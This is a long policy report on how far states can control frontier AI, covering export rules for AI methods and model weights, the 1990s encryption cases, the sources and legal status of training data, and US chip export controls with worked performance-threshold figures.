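A secrecy order could stop an AI company from disclosing a method it had tried to patent. But AI companies now keep many of their most valuable methods as trade secrets, so they never file the patent applications that would expose those methods to an order. And if a researcher publishes a method first, an order can do little to keep it secret.

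### What the export rules leave out

Most American controls on civilian technology are in the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information someone needs to develop, make or use a product. *Part 734* defines what they cover and leave out.

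Under § 734.7, unclassified technology and software fall outside the regulations once someone has published them, for example on a public website. An author can send a manuscript to a journal or an open conference without a licence, even if the reviewers are foreign, as long as the author intends the work to become public. Section 734.8 excludes the results of fundamental research, meaning science, engineering or mathematics that researchers ordinarily publish and have not agreed to restrict for commercial or national-security reasons. Company researchers can qualify too, but a result can come under the regulations if their employer decides to keep it private.

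Whether an item needs a licence depends on whether it is on the Commerce Control List, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for.

A company can also "export" technology without sending anything abroad. Under § 734.13, showing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. The rule doesn't treat people with American permanent residence or asylum as foreign. Because American laboratories have so many foreign researchers, the rule would matter a great deal if the Commerce Department put AI training methods on its control list.

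The bureau wrote these exclusions and can rewrite them. It states in § 734.1(c) that Part 734 describes how far it has used its legal authority, not how far that authority extends. It has already made two exceptions to the rule on published material in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, which keep controls on some encryption software and on files posted online that a machine can use directly to make a gun. The bureau could add an exception for AI model weights without waiting for Congress, though it would probably have to defend it in court. It could also act quickly, because it can put a rule into effect before taking public comments.

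The government can also restrict publication of research it pays for by making clearance a condition of the grant. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) included an official answer, which the bureau has since replaced, about a scientist whose Department of Energy grant had this condition. Publishing without clearance would not have violated the export rules, but the scientist could have faced civil or criminal penalties under other laws. A privately funded AI researcher has made no such agreement with the government, so private funding reduces government control in this respect.

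### The fight over encryption

The fight over encryption in the 1990s is the closest precedent for an attempt to control AI software. At the time, the State Department treated strong encryption as a munition. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

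The government didn't apply its export controls on encryption to printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. The current regulations still don't cover a printed book of encryption source code, though they can cover the same code in electronic form.

The controls worked better on companies. Netscape offered its web browser, then the leading one, with strong encryption in the United States and much weaker encryption abroad. A company with American customers, offices and executives could not ignore the rules as easily as anonymous users copying a free program could.

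Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, both as a paper and as source code. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states agreed, by two votes to one, that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on publication. The panel stressed that its ruling was narrow. It covered source code, which people can read, and left open the status of object code, which computers run. The full appeals court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place because the government changed the rules first.

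Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. In 2000 a different appeals court held in his case that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also held that judges should consider what code can do when it runs, and that national security can outweigh the interest in speech. The court didn't strike down the export rules, but sent the case back to the trial court to consider the government's new rules.

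President Clinton had begun loosening the controls in November 1996, when he moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department. Companies could then export moderately strong encryption products if they committed to building in a way for officials to recover the keys. His order kept encryption software under export controls because of what it could do, regardless of any information it might convey. The Commerce Department made a larger change in January 2000, when it let companies export most consumer encryption products after a review and let people post source code online if they notified the government.

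The courts settled less than people often claim. One appeals court has held that source code is protected speech, but no surviving appeals ruling from these cases bars the government from requiring a licence to publish it. The Supreme Court never heard either case.

Anyone claiming a right to publish model weights would probably have a harder time in court than Bernstein or Junger did. Weights resemble object code more than source code, because although researchers do study them, nobody learns an idea by reading billions of numbers. Courts would probably give much stronger protection to a paper describing a training method than to the weights that method produced.

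### The attempt to control model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* extended export controls to model weights and put new limits on chips. This "AI diffusion rule" created a control-list entry, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 executive order.

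A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to anyone in any country. The bureau would have applied a presumption of denial to applications, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). An exception covered many transfers to companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries. The control also covered weights trained abroad on advanced chips made with American technology or equipment, according to the law firm King & Spalding. A cloud company helping certain foreign customers train such a model was supposed to ask whether they intended to export it.

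The bureau explained that model designs and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reverse-engineer, while training new weights is much harder. It also warned that thieves could copy stolen weights and send them anywhere instantly. The new entry therefore covered the weights but not published methods.

The rule required no licence for open-weight models. The bureau called this its general practice, and cited a July 2024 report by another part of the Commerce Department that recommended monitoring open models but not restricting them for now. The rule also put no new restrictions on using a closed model over the internet.

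Because open models were exempt, a company might have needed a licence to send its weights to one laboratory in Brazil, but not to post them for the whole world, including China. Few companies would give away an expensive model just to avoid applying for a licence. But a company that already wanted to release its weights, as Meta did at the time, could have released a model of any capability without one.

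The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most of the diffusion rule's requirements were due to apply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The rescission took another 18 months, and until then companies had only the government's promise of non-enforcement to rely on. GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) warned exporters that the diffusion rule was still legally in force and that violations had a five-year statute of limitations.

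The bureau formally rescinded most of the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that this removed the entry for model weights, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that it also removed the related rule on weights produced abroad. So by early December 2026, American export rules no longer had a general control written for model weights.

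The Commerce Department can still restrict a particular company without issuing a general rule, by sending it an is-informed letter. The letter, normally unpublished, tells the company that a given activity now needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes this as a power over activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction, and says the department has used it fairly regularly for chip exports to China. A letter is much quicker than a regulation, but outsiders can't easily check whether the danger is real or whether the department has treated rival companies alike.

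### Andreessen's claim about classifying mathematics

According to Marc Andreessen, officials claimed a much broader power to classify AI mathematics, as the government had once classified physics. He did not name them, so his account is hard to confirm or deny. The Biden administration's published diffusion rule, by contrast, exempted open weights and did not restrict published methods. That doesn't disprove his account, because officials can suggest something in a meeting without it ever becoming policy.

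Ordinary classification would not have given the officials that power. President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification covered only information that the government owned, produced or controlled, and barred officials from classifying basic research not clearly related to national security. It would not normally cover mathematics that a private company developed with its own money.

The officials Andreessen described were right that the government had kept large parts of nuclear physics secret, but it did so under a special statute, and the secrecy began with research the government had funded. Congress could try to pass a similar law for future AI discoveries, and the *Progressive* case suggests that a judge might enforce it in extreme circumstances. But no law could make the transformer design secret again, because developers around the world already use it.

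### One method in three forms

Suppose researchers at a California company find a way to train a model with half the usual compute. They have no government funding and have not applied for a patent. As of early December 2026, the government's power over their method depends on what the company does with it.

If the company posts a paper describing the method, § 734.7 takes the paper outside the export regulations. Chinese researchers can read it, and the company needs no licence even if the method would help them. The government would need another legal power, such as a new statute, to stop the paper, and would almost certainly face a First Amendment challenge.

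Suppose the company keeps the method in an internal document and shows it to an Indian engineer on a temporary visa. Because the method is unpublished, it is subject to the regulations if it counts as "technology", and showing it to her is then a deemed export to India. The company probably doesn't need a licence, because the control list has no general entry for AI training methods. But the bureau could add one, and the company would then need a licence before showing her the document. If she became a permanent resident, showing her the document would no longer be a deemed export. The company could also publish the method, because § 734.7 doesn't require permission to publish unclassified technology.

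When AI companies stopped publishing their best methods, they gave up the legal exclusion that had protected those methods from export controls. This partly reverses the argument that open publication puts frontier AI outside government control. The government has made little use of its power over these unpublished methods so far.

Third, the company could use the method to train a model and let anyone download the weights. Under the bureau's practice, these weights count as published, so the company needs no licence. However, the exclusion requires that people be free to pass the material on, and some "open" models might not qualify because their licences limit redistribution.

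If the company offered the weights only to chosen customers abroad, it would be exporting unpublished material. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that making software available for download outside the United States has long counted as an export. Under the diffusion rule, the company would have needed a licence if its model exceeded the compute threshold and no exception applied. It probably wouldn't need one now, unless the destination, customer or intended use triggered another restriction.

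Most foreign customers never receive the weights of a closed model, because they use it over the internet. Wiley Rein notes that the bureau has historically not treated remote use of software as an export if the customer couldn't download the software or receive controlled technology. The government took a broader view in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models. National Law Review (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

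The bureau's authority over remote use of computing power is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau asked Congress for a law on remote access to chips before issuing its own rule in November, apparently because it thought it needed one. A company challenging an order against remote use of its model could cite both the bureau's earlier advice and its request to Congress.

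## Whether training data are public and beyond government reach

American export rules don't cover text that is already public, and most language models learned first from public text. Some people therefore argue that a government cannot withhold the raw material of AI as it can withhold uranium, which is largely true of web pages copied years ago. But many of the most useful websites now block AI crawlers, one developer has agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books, and developers increasingly rely on data that were never public.

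### How developers build a training set

Most language models begin by learning to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Developers usually get most of this text from a web crawl, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Common Crawl, a non-profit, has collected hundreds of billions of pages since 2008 and lets anyone download them. Many of these pages are spam or near-copies of other pages, so developers filter out poor text and remove duplicates. They then add smaller collections, such as books, encyclopedias, scientific papers, computer code and text licensed from publishers, and decide how often each one should appear in training.

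OpenAI described this process in unusual detail in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. It started with 41 monthly batches of Common Crawl from 2016 to 2019, or 45 terabytes of compressed text. It kept pages that resembled high-quality reference text and removed near-duplicates, which left 570 gigabytes, about 1% of the original. It then added four smaller collections, including WebText2, a set of web pages gathered by following links.

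| Source | Share of training | Tokens available | Average times seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 60% | 410 billion | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 22% | 19 billion | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 8% | 12 billion | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 8% | 55 billion | 0.43 |
| English Wikipedia | 3% | 3 billion | 3.4 |

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, of which 60%, or 180 billion, came from a filtered version of Common Crawl. The filtered crawl contained 410 billion tokens, so training used only about 44% of it, while repeating Wikipedia more than three times. OpenAI accepted that the model might learn some texts too closely in exchange for better average text quality.

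Even this training mix included undisclosed data. OpenAI described Books1 and Books2 only as internet-based collections of books, and *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that the company had not released them. Together they made up 16% of the training. Other developers used books from known but legally doubtful sources. *The Pile* (2021) describes Books3 as a copy of the contents of Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. According to *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* (2023), Books3 held around 200,000 books from pirate sources, most of them recent enough to be under copyright, and Meta used it to train LLaMA.

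Code has become a large part of training data since then. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) breaks down Dolma, an open collection of about three trillion tokens, into 2,479 billion from Common Crawl, 411 billion from the code-sharing site GitHub, 89 billion from Reddit and 70 billion from academic papers. Wikipedia, its sister project Wikibooks and the free books of Project Gutenberg supplied only about 10 billion. Developers often make up for such small shares by repeating the scarce material. In one mix, *Dolma* (2024) doubled the weight of papers, encyclopedia articles and books.

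Few leading developers publish this much detail now. Meta described the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.3 only as a new mix of public online data, and DeepSeek called the 14.8 trillion used for its V3 model diverse and high-quality. OpenAI said it also trained GPT-4o on proprietary data, including paywalled material obtained through partnerships. Wan and colleagues found that training data are among the subjects companies disclose least about. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30 out of 100 on the researchers' transparency index, even though all three had released open-weight models.

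Outsiders can sometimes infer part of the mix of text in a model's undisclosed training data. A developer builds its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, by repeatedly joining the pairs of symbols that occur together most often in a sample of text. The order of the joins shows how common different languages and kinds of text were in that sample. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) used this to estimate that 39% of the text behind GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, compared with about 3% for GPT-3.5's. But a developer can build a tokenizer from one sample and train the model on another, so these estimates may not match the training data.

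### How much public text is left

If public text is running out, whoever controls the rest gains bargaining power. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much public text there is and when developers might use it up. The 2024 revision puts Google's index at about 250 billion web pages. At about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and about four bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allows for uncertainty in each number gives a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

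Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could train on only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without making a model much worse. They also thought that training on the same text several times could make the stock up to five times as useful. After both adjustments, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revision, gives an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

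The largest training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would grow thirtyfold in just under four years, reaching 300 trillion tokens in 2028. The full forecasting model also has 2028 as its median date for the exhaustion of public text, with a range of 2026 to 2032. Public text would run out sooner if developers trained smaller models on more text to make them cheaper to run.

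The 2022 version of this forecast predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Epoch AI then raised its estimate of the stock because researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages can be better than curated collections, and that models can train on the same text more than once without much loss. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) says that the gains from repetition usually shrink after about four passes. In September 2026 Silicon Canals was still relying on Epoch AI's 2024 estimate.

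Developers could turn to text that isn't public. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social-media platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of one quadrillion tokens. They doubted that developers would use much of it because of privacy law, its low average quality and its division among rival companies. Even if one developer got all of it, that would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

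### Reachable, licensed and lawful to copy

People who call training data public may mean that it is reachable (a crawler can fetch it without a password), licensed (its owner has permitted the use) or lawful to copy, with or without the owner's permission.

Wikipedia articles are freely available online, and their licence allows reuse on certain conditions. A newspaper article outside a paywall is also available online but usually not licensed for training, and American courts have not settled whether a developer may copy it without a licence. A pirated novel may be as easy to download, but a developer that keeps a copy can owe the author money. A printed novel isn't on the web, but a federal judge ruled in 2025 that Anthropic could lawfully buy printed books and scan them for training.

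Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away. The file has no legal force of its own and crawlers can ignore it, although the major search engines respect it. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) measured how many sites had begun to use it against AI companies. They examined about 14,000 websites that supplied text to three widely used training collections, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. One sample combined the 2,000 sites that supplied the most tokens to each collection, and another contained 10,000 sites chosen at random. The researchers used archived copies to trace how each site's robots.txt and terms of service changed between 2016 and April 2024.

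In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in the full collections came from sites that fully blocked at least one of seven organisations (five AI developers and two web archives). By April 2024 the share was 5% to 7%. Among the largest sources, the share rose in a year from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, and among news sites in that group it rose from 3% to nearly 45%. Terms of service were stricter than these blocks and restricted crawling or AI use for about 45% of the tokens in C4.

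These figures overstate the loss to any one company because a site counts as restricted if it blocks just one of the seven. Among C4's largest sources, sites holding 26% of tokens fully blocked OpenAI's crawlers, compared with 4% for Meta's and 1% for Google's search crawler. The restrictions also came too late to affect text that developers had already copied. C4 dates from April 2019, and anyone who has it can still train on it.

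Since then, blocking has spread further among popular sites but remains rare on the rest of the web. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that 10.6% of the million most popular sites and 25.2% of the top thousand fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler in late summer 2025. Roughly 75% of the publishers in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites in five EU countries in October 2026 and found that only 0.7% of German sites and 3.8% of Czech ones had opted out of AI training. The site lists came from Common Crawl, so they tended to miss sites that block its crawler, and they left out about a third of the Slovak opt-outs.

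Publishers have a commercial reason to block AI crawlers, which send them few visitors for the number of pages they fetch. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites mid-2025 figures from Cloudflare, a company that carries over 16% of internet traffic. Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, while OpenAI's fetched 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000. Blocking may also lower the quality of the web data still open to crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60% of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9% of misinformation sites.

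So far website owners and their service providers have done most of this, with some support from governments. EU law allows developers to mine text they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out in machine-readable form, and the AI Act obliges developers to respect these opt-outs. But often the owner doesn't make the choice. Lawenda traced 78% of the Czech opt-outs to default settings at platforms and hosting companies. A government that wanted to change the number of opt-outs could probably achieve more by regulating a few such companies than by trying to persuade millions of site owners.

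### Copyright

Copyright gives courts power over publicly available text. In the United States, the main question is whether training counts as fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

| Case | What the court said about training | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Authors v. Anthropic (US) | Fair use, but keeping a library of pirated books was not | $1.5 billion settlement, finally approved in July 2026 |
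| Authors v. Meta (US) | Fair use on the evidence these authors offered | Meta won on training in June 2025; a claim about sharing pirated files remained |
| New York Times v. OpenAI and Microsoft (US) | No ruling yet | Awaiting a decision on fair use in November 2026 |
| GEMA v. OpenAI (Germany) | Storing song lyrics in a model infringes copyright | Munich court ruled in November 2025, subject to appeal |
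| Getty Images v. Stability AI (UK) | None, because Getty dropped the training claim; the model itself is not an infringing copy | Getty got permission to appeal in December 2025 |
| ANI v. OpenAI (India) | Provisionally lawful if the copies come from lawful sources | Injunction refused in 2026; main case continues |

Judge William Alsup objected to how Anthropic got its books, because it had saved more than 7 million pirated copies in a central library. The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* reports that the company might have owed hundreds of billions of dollars at trial. The $1.5 billion settlement is the largest known in an American copyright case, but Anthropic did not have to withdraw Claude, and at its May 2026 revenue rate it would take in that much in about 12 days. The case gave developers a strong reason to buy books instead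 of pirating them, but little reason to stop training on them.

The judge in the Meta case, Vince Chhabria, was much more doubtful about training. He thought it would often be unlawful because a model can flood the market with works that compete with the originals, but the writers suing Meta had offered no evidence of this. Publishers have a better chance to offer it in the New York Times case. Digiday's *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense* reports that court filings unsealed in September 2026 show OpenAI's head of ChatGPT calling its products "largely substitutive, period". One lawyer Digiday interviewed thought this would probably destroy the fair-use defence, while others thought it was damaging but not decisive. Seven AI companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, have also signed licensing deals with publishers, which helps the Times argue that such text has a market price.

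*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works. The Times originally asked the court to order the destruction of models and training sets containing its work. Such an order would be much stronger evidence of state control over frontier AI than the Anthropic settlement, because the developer would lose a model as well as money.

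But the US government doesn't want that result. On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI, apparently the first time it had intervened in an AI training case. It argued that the country has a strong interest, partly for national security, in courts rejecting the claim that such training breaks copyright law (Reuters, in The Straits Times' *US government backs OpenAI in New York Times copyright case*). The New York Times replied that the administration was siding with trillion-dollar companies against the people whose work they had stolen (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Backs OpenAI In New York Times' Copyright Case*, 2026). The brief does not bind the court, but it suggests that Washington has so little control over training data partly because it has chosen not to seek more.

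Courts elsewhere have reached different results, partly because they faced different facts. The Munich court ruled against OpenAI because ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of well-known German songs, which the court took as proof that the model contained copies. In India, the news agency ANI could not get ChatGPT to repeat its articles word for word. The Delhi judge still excluded pirate libraries and paywalled sites accessed without permission from the sources that OpenAI could lawfully copy (The Decoder's *Delhi High Court hands OpenAI a win*). In London, Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. Even a strict national copyright law may not reach copying done in another country.

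### Privacy law and bulk data

Privacy law covers some data that copyright does not, and regulators have used it to make developers stop using data they had already collected. In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission took the social network X to court over its use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company. X agreed to stop using posts it had collected between May and August, and later made the commitment permanent. Meta paused a similar plan after the same regulator objected, then went ahead in May 2025 with a clearer way for users to opt out.

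American regulators can go further in some cases. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete users' photos and the face-recognition models it had developed with them. Everalbum was a small company with a specialised product, and no regulator has forced a leading developer to delete a frontier model. Removing one person's data from a finished language model is also very hard without retraining it. The Irish case shows that a regulator can take a particular set of data away from a company, but X's concession covered a few months of European posts, and Musk's company continued to develop Grok.

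The United States also restricts who can receive Americans' data. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 prohibits or limits deals that would give China, Russia and four other countries access to large sets of sensitive personal data. The threshold is 100 people for genomes and 10,000 for health records. The rule exempts information already widely and lawfully available to the public. It could stop a Chinese developer from buying a large set of American hospital records, but not from collecting data from ordinary websites.

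### Rules on disclosure

Regulators can't easily enforce any of these laws without knowing what a company trained on. The EU's AI Act therefore requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), this requirement has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission published the template for the summary nine days earlier. The template covers the main data sets and the web domains that supplied the most text, but not every work.

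The rule had little effect on the leading companies in its first months. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found no such summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI by March 2026. They found only five to assess, mostly from open-source developers, and passed four. The best came from Apertus, a Swiss public project, so cost can't be what stopped much richer companies from publishing one. Blankvoort and colleagues suspected that the companies were taking advantage of a delay in enforcement, since the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaking the rule.

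California's training-data disclosure law took effect on 1 January 2026. AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* points out that copyright lawsuits give developers a reason to say as little as possible, because a vague disclosure is easier to defend in court. Copyright law and disclosure law can therefore conflict, since a company may prefer to risk a fine for saying too little if every admission about its training data might become evidence in a lawsuit.

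### Data that companies make for themselves

Web text is no longer the only important source of training data. Wan and colleagues observe that newer methods, such as reinforcement learning, have shifted attention away from training on the internet. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. A company can build "environments" for these tasks that nobody can get by crawling the web, such as a copy of an online shop or a piece of software with a bug, and use a program to check whether the model completed each task.

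For tasks that need human expertise, AI companies pay doctors, lawyers and programmers, often through specialist contractors, to write hard problems, with reference answers or grading instructions. Paid writing can't replace the web as a source of bulk text. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing full-time for a year would produce 70 trillion words and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers buy expert work for its difficulty, and a few thousand good problems can be useful because a model can attempt each one many times.

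Users are another source of private data. OpenAI trains on conversations from its consumer products unless the user opts out, and Anthropic adopted a similar policy in 2025. Google's chief executive said in May 2026 that its systems were processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, according to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026). That monthly total is about the same as Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of all the text on the web, but Google's figure includes machine-written and repeated text, and much of it would be useless for training. Records of what people asked for and whether they accepted the answer are probably more useful than the rest.

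Models can also write training text, known as synthetic data. It works best where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and programming. Elsewhere, models trained repeatedly on their own output can produce more uniform and less realistic text. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* describes an attempt to avoid this by training a generator to produce new text that stays faithful to a human-written source. This method gets more training data out of existing human text but still needs some to start from.

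In distillation, the synthetic text comes from somebody else's stronger model. Its answers can include worked steps, which are more useful for training than the result alone. Companies generally forbid customers to build competing models this way, but they have to detect the violations among millions of ordinary requests. They can close suspicious accounts or hide the model's reasoning. A government can restrict foreign access to the stronger model, as the US government did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. Such a restriction would also cut off ordinary customers, and it might miss people who connect through another country.

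### Who gains from private data

The move to private data strengthens the largest companies against smaller rivals, since a newcomer can download Common Crawl but not several years of ChatGPT conversations. Its effect on governments depends mainly on where the company is. Courts and regulators can give orders to the owner of private data. In the New York Times case, a judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, whereas no comparable order could retrieve all the copies of Common Crawl. A government with no leading developer in its territory can regulate the use of its citizens' data but may be unable to inspect or obtain the resulting training set.

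Even the home government may not know which data to ask for. Outsiders could study GPT-3's main sources of training data, but they can't study a private collection of expert problems unless the company shows it to them. Some private data are also easier to replace than they seem. A rival with good programmers can build its own reinforcement-learning environments, then use compute to generate millions of attempts. To the extent that developers can make data this way, a government that controls their access to chips also limits how much data they can make.

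Governments hold valuable data themselves. The weapons laboratories have the records of more than 1,000 American nuclear tests, and many of those records are secret under the Atomic Energy Act. Other agencies have satellite images, medical records, tax files and the results of publicly funded experiments. President Trump's Genesis Mission is meant to train scientific models on federal data sets. A government can decide who may use such data, for what purpose and on whose computers.

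A government loses control of its data when it publishes them. AlphaFold 2 was trained on the Protein Data Bank, an open archive of protein structures that American agencies help to fund and anyone can use. When US health agencies took down web pages and data sets in January 2025, archivists had already saved many of them.

A government can stop a project that depends on unpublished records it controls. In 2025 NHS England paused work on Foresight, a model trained on anonymised health records from 57 million people, after doctors' groups questioned whether the project had permission to use them. The researchers had no other source for those records. A frontier developer with books, code and hundreds of millions of users depends much less on any one government archive, so refusing it access would probably make its model worse at some tasks without stopping the training run.

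## Whether chips and export controls are a working chokepoint

A government that can't withhold training data may still be able to withhold chips. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. This is the largest test so far of whether a state can control frontier AI through a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can cut others off. China has far fewer chips than the United States, but its best models are only months behind.

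### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models. Because it is an American company, the Commerce Department can forbid it to sell them to China, and Nvidia has complied even when that cost it billions of dollars. The US government can also block Chinese companies from buying chip-design software, most of which comes from three companies, two of them American. It did so in May 2025 and lifted the restriction in early July as part of a trade truce. Neither restriction stops Chinese companies from designing chips. According to *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*, Huawei's Ascend 910C has about three-quarters of the processing performance of Nvidia's H200.

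China has more trouble manufacturing chips than designing them. The finest circuits need ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, and the Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China. Since 2023 it has also required licences for the more advanced machines of the previous generation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended American rules to more chipmaking equipment built abroad, but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which run their own controls. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, relies on older ASML machines and exposes each layer of a chip several times, which is slower and ruins more chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine that had not yet produced working chips.

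Chinese designers prefer to use TSMC's factories in Taiwan. American export rules cover chips made abroad with American tools or software, so Washington can bar TSMC from making advanced AI chips for them. But this works only if the foundry knows who its customer is. In 2024 researchers found that a Huawei processor contained TSMC silicon, which another Chinese company had apparently ordered. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out extra checks for foundries and for the companies that package and test chips. They now start by presuming that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips. In November 2026 the bureau removed two ways of overcoming that presumption when the designer has ties to China.

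An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor (six in the H200). Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make nearly all of it. The United States placed this memory under export control in December 2024 (Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*). By September 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues considered it the bottleneck in Huawei's output (*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, 2025).

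The last step is the data centre, whose owner decides who may use the chips, including customers in other countries. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), before November 2026 exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated. A Malaysian company not covered by these rules could buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese company.

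The United States therefore holds the design step alone and shares the others with allies. China has its own chokepoint in rare earths, metals used in magnets and chipmaking equipment. In November 2025, after China agreed to suspend new limits on rare earth exports, the United States suspended a rule extending its trade restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies for one year (Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*). American officials can use chip controls only as far as they are willing to accept retaliation.

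### How the rules measure a chip

Export officials need a number that separates a powerful AI chip from an ordinary one. The October 2023 rule, printed in the Federal Register (2023), uses total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations the chip can do per second. A multiply-accumulate is a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic arithmetic of a neural network, so it counts as two operations. Bit length is the number of bits in the numbers the chip multiplies. Chips usually work faster with shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length puts the formats on roughly the same scale. If the formats give different results, the highest one counts.

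The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) lists the H100 and the H200 at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. This figure already counts multiplication and addition as separate operations, so each chip's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Nvidia's H20 performs 296 trillion operations per second, so its TPP is 2,368.

The rule also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced silicon in square millimetres. Without this measure, a buyer could get around the TPP limit by using a larger number of small, efficient chips. Each of the three Nvidia chips has a silicon area of about 814 square millimetres.

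| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Under the 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Restricted |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Below every threshold |

The top tier covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if the density is 5.92 or more. The H100 and H200 are at more than three times both the 4,800 and 5.92 thresholds. Claims that they exceed the limits almost tenfold apparently compare them with 1,600. A lower tier covers chips with a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 falls short of the first lower-tier test by 32 points of TPP and the second by 0.3 in density. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia cut down its H100 design to fit under the limits.

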